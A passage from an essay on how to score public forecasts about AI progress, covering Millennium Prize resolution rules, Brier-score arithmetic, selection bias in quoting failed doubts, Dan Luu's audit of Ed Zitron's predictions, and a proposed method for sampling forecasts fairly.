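| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | 0.476 | 0.096 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

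If the question is only whether AI has solved such a problem, the answer became yes in September 2026 with the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the "if yes" columns apply. But under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland put his forecast near zero because a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027.

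He will therefore get an almost perfect score for 2027, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. He earned that score by reading the rules, so it is weak evidence about his view of AI. If Todd's 7% answered the same question, it will also score well, despite his own verdict on it.

The 2030 forecasts could still go either way. Mayland points out that the institute announced that the proof of the Poincaré conjecture met the conditions seven years after it was published. A similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes decision in 2033. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible only through "a controversial loophole". Williams says the solution that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced in November is stronger.

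The Riemann proof has a different obstacle. The Clay Mathematics Institute commented on the proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone doesn't meet the prize rules, and mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

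The score also depends on how much human help the question allows. The panel's question lets an AI "substantially assist", so Claude's work with Alpöge could count. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed paper, so the Riemann proof probably wouldn't count there. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, which isn't directly comparable with the panel's 20.4% because the two questions have different criteria.

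In early 2025, according to Mayland, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI, a rival, announced a solution to one about 20 months later. Hassabis was close on the date, but his statement can't be scored because he said only "might" and gave no probability.

No AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem by June 2025, the deadline in Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, so doubters were right about that earlier date. A forecast of 1% on that question scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0. Someone who believed AI would never solve such a problem would have had a flawless record on the subject until September 2026.

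### Forecasts that are still open

Litt's bet with Besiroglu, that AI would not be writing papers of the highest quality by 2030, is an awkward case because Litt has conceded but the event hasn't happened. His concession settles who pays, while the forecast stays open. A scorer can calculate a provisional result by weighting the two possible scores. If Litt's original forecast was 25%, the most that his odds allow, and the chance of success is now 95%, his expected Brier score is

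0.95 × 0.5625 + 0.05 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.54

But the 95% is itself a forecast, so this figure doesn't belong in a list of settled results. The concession should also get its own score in 2030. If Litt meant that success was 95% likely and no such papers appear, the concession will score 0.90 and his original view only 0.0625.

However, leaving out open forecasts creates a bias, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and 20 of them do happen, eight by the end of 2026. Scoring only those eight gives an average Brier score of 0.64, which looks terrible. Scoring all 100 in 2030 gives 0.16, the best possible average for someone who can't tell the events apart.

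Every settled claim of "never" is wrong, because such a claim can be settled only by failing. Scoring only settled claims is therefore completely biased against "never". A fairer method is to choose a date in advance and score what the claim implies for that date. For example, "Language models will never beat a super grandmaster" implies that none will do so by the end of 2026, which has been right so far. "Language models will never prove an open conjecture" has already failed the same test.

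We can compare forecasts before the outcome is known. On the chess question, if a model wins in time, Khoja's 80% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 and the traders' 42% will get 0.34, where lower is better. If none does, Khoja will score 0.64 and the traders 0.18. Khoja has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 61%, halfway between the two forecasts.

### What Todd found

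Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

Todd forecast that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives several reasons for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. And he had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers, like those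 in FrontierMath, and having new insights. People who doubted that AI would solve open problems often made that last assumption.

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Scoring a median date requires converting it into a probability. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5%. Given the September result, that forecast has a logarithmic loss of 3.1. The researchers may well have expected the chance to rise over time, in which case their figure for 2026 was lower.

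According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", which suggests a very low probability but isn't a numerical estimate.

Todd's evidence is good on the direction of the errors, because panel members gave their numbers in advance. It is weaker on the forecasters' general skill, because the benchmark scores, the length of tasks that models can complete and the results in mathematics all depend on how fast the same models improve. A forecaster who misjudged that rate would get all three wrong. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

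### Selection and a fair sample

A different selection of forecasts can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the 12, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two results don't contradict each other, because Todd drew mostly on numerical forecasts from panels and surveys, while the ledger covers bold statements by well-known people.

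Doubts about AI go through a similar filter. After the Riemann proof, people had a reason to look up who had said it couldn't happen, but nobody has much reason to quote the person who correctly doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem by June 2025. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 doubts prove correct and 50 fail, and that people quote each failed doubt 20 times as often as each correct one. More than half of the quotations will then be of failed doubts, even though 95% of the doubts were correct.

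The programmer Dan Luu tried to limit this problem in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), which checks the predictions of the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. A Reddit user had posted a list of Zitron's failed predictions, but it might have been biased, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a new list that favoured neither correct nor incorrect predictions. He then read or skimmed the linked posts, corrected ChatGPT's misreadings, and removed claims that couldn't be tested or were almost bound to be true. He scored only predictions that had resolved, and found nearly all of them wrong.

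Reading the original predictions affected how they were scored. The Reddit list counted it as a failure that OpenAI had not collapsed within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't count this as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. Safe predictions like this can distort an average. Ten confident failures have an average Brier score of about 1, but adding 990 safe predictions that come true lowers it to about 0.01.

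Luu also left out Zitron's claim that progress towards artificial general intelligence will never happen, since nobody can ever confirm it. He left out a prediction that a company would have to add subscriptions because it had no deadline, so it could come true but couldn't be proved wrong.

The audit is a useful example of how to score predictions, but it has limits. Luu chose Zitron for his prominence, so the result is weak evidence about sceptics in general. Most of the predictions concern companies and overall AI progress rather than chess or theorems, and ChatGPT's list wasn't a random sample. Luu also knew the outcomes when deciding which claims were too vague to keep. He expected the post to contain errors and suggested that a team rating the predictions independently would do better.

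A fair test of the doubts about chess and mathematics could go like this:

1. Define the collection to search before looking at any outcomes, for example every article and talk from 2023 to 2025 in a fixed set of publications and conferences that mentions language models together with chess or open problems.
2. Pick items at random and extract every prediction in them, optimistic or pessimistic.
3. Have two readers who don't know the authors restate each prediction as an event with a date and a probability, and record how often they disagree.
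4. Score all the predictions on checking dates fixed in advance, and report how many were too vague to score.
5. Compare the scores with those of a simple rule, such as giving every event the same probability.

The third step is the hardest. By December 2026 almost any reader would know that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and would struggle to read a doubt from 2024 as people understood it then. Asking many people the same dated question in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, avoids this problem.
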